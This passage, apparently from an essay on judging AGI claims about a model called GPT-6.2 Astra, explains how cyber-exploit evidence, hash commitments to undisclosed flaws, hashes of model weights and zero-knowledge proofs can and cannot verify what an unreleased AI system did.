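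Martin also reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, though not very strong, because developers had restricted access to their best hacking models and attacks may lag behind new abilities. His report also predates GPT-6.2 Astra by about two months. In response to the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately. A modest probability of danger is enough to justify such advice, and AISI's test easily establishes that.

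### Secrecy and who did what

A proof is valid regardless of who wrote it, and a working exploit works for anyone who runs it. This makes them strong evidence, but it also means that checking them doesn't reveal who produced them. Someone who runs an exploit can't tell whether a model found it alone, a person pointed the model to the right file, or the company used a different model for the hard part.

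The Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI credits to an internal model and not to Astra, is an example. Mathematicians can check the proof without knowing which model found it, but anyone judging whether Astra is an AGI needs to know. The AGI Society treats the proof as relevant evidence of the broader abilities OpenAI is developing, which seems fair. But outsiders can't give the internal model another problem, so they can't find out whether the proof was typical of its work or its best result in a thousand attempts.

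AISI avoided the problem of authorship by running the models itself. Outsiders can't do this with an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. Cryptographers have invented ways to prove some things without revealing them, and two of these are relevant to claims about AI.

One is to publish a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. Computing the string is easy, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files that give the same string. A person who has found a flaw can use this as follows:

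1. She writes a report of the flaw and adds a long random number, so that nobody can identify the report by hashing likely guesses.
2. She computes the hash of the result and publishes only the hash.
3. After the developer has fixed the flaw, she publishes the report and the random number.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again and see that it matches.

The match shows that she had the report when she published the hash, and that she hasn't changed it since. To cheat, she would need two different reports with the same hash. With a 256-bit hash, finding a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

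Anthropic did something similar. dig.watch reports that in April it published cryptographic commitments to the details of undisclosed flaws and promised to release those details once patches were in place. This was much better than a bare assertion, because Anthropic could not swap in flaws that someone else had found in the meantime.

However, until the finder reveals the report behind a commitment, nobody can tell whether it describes a real flaw, a mistake or something unrelated, so a thousand hashes are not evidence of a thousand flaws. The number of commitments left unopened also matters, because a finder who commits to a hundred guesses and reveals only the correct ones will look far more skillful than she is. And a commitment contains no evidence of who or what found the flaw.

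A developer could also publish a hash of a model's weights file before a test. An auditor with access to the file could later confirm that the tested model was the one the company sells. This would have helped with the two versions of Mythos Preview, and it would make it harder to credit one model with another's work. But the hash would only identify the system. Someone who finds a security flaw eventually publishes a report that others can easily check, but a developer has no equivalent report to show that a system is generally intelligent.

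Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that every checker must itself be checked, had proposed another approach in 2012 using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. He imagined an inventor who has built an AGI worth trillions of dollars and wants to prove it without handing it over.

In a standard example, you want to convince a color-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colors. Your friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, your friend can be nearly certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

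Yampolskiy combined this idea with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. The inventor would solve puzzles that are "AI-complete," meaning that only a system with human-level intelligence could solve them. The person checking would learn that the inventor has such a system, but not how it works.

The inventor could cheat by hiring people to solve the puzzles, so the test would have to require more answers, or faster ones, than people could supply. A more serious problem is knowing whether a puzzle is AI-complete. Ordinary CAPTCHAs, like chess, were supposed to be too hard for narrow programs, but such programs learned to read the distorted letters. If a narrow system can solve the puzzles, solving them doesn't prove that the inventor has a general one.

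Zero-knowledge proofs work because both sides know exactly what statement is being proved, such as "these balls are different colors." Nobody has defined "this system is generally intelligent" precisely enough for a few rounds of questions to settle it. Secrecy isn't the main obstacle, since anyone with access to Astra can already test it on any problem they like without learning how it works inside. People who have done so for months still disagree about whether it is an AGI.
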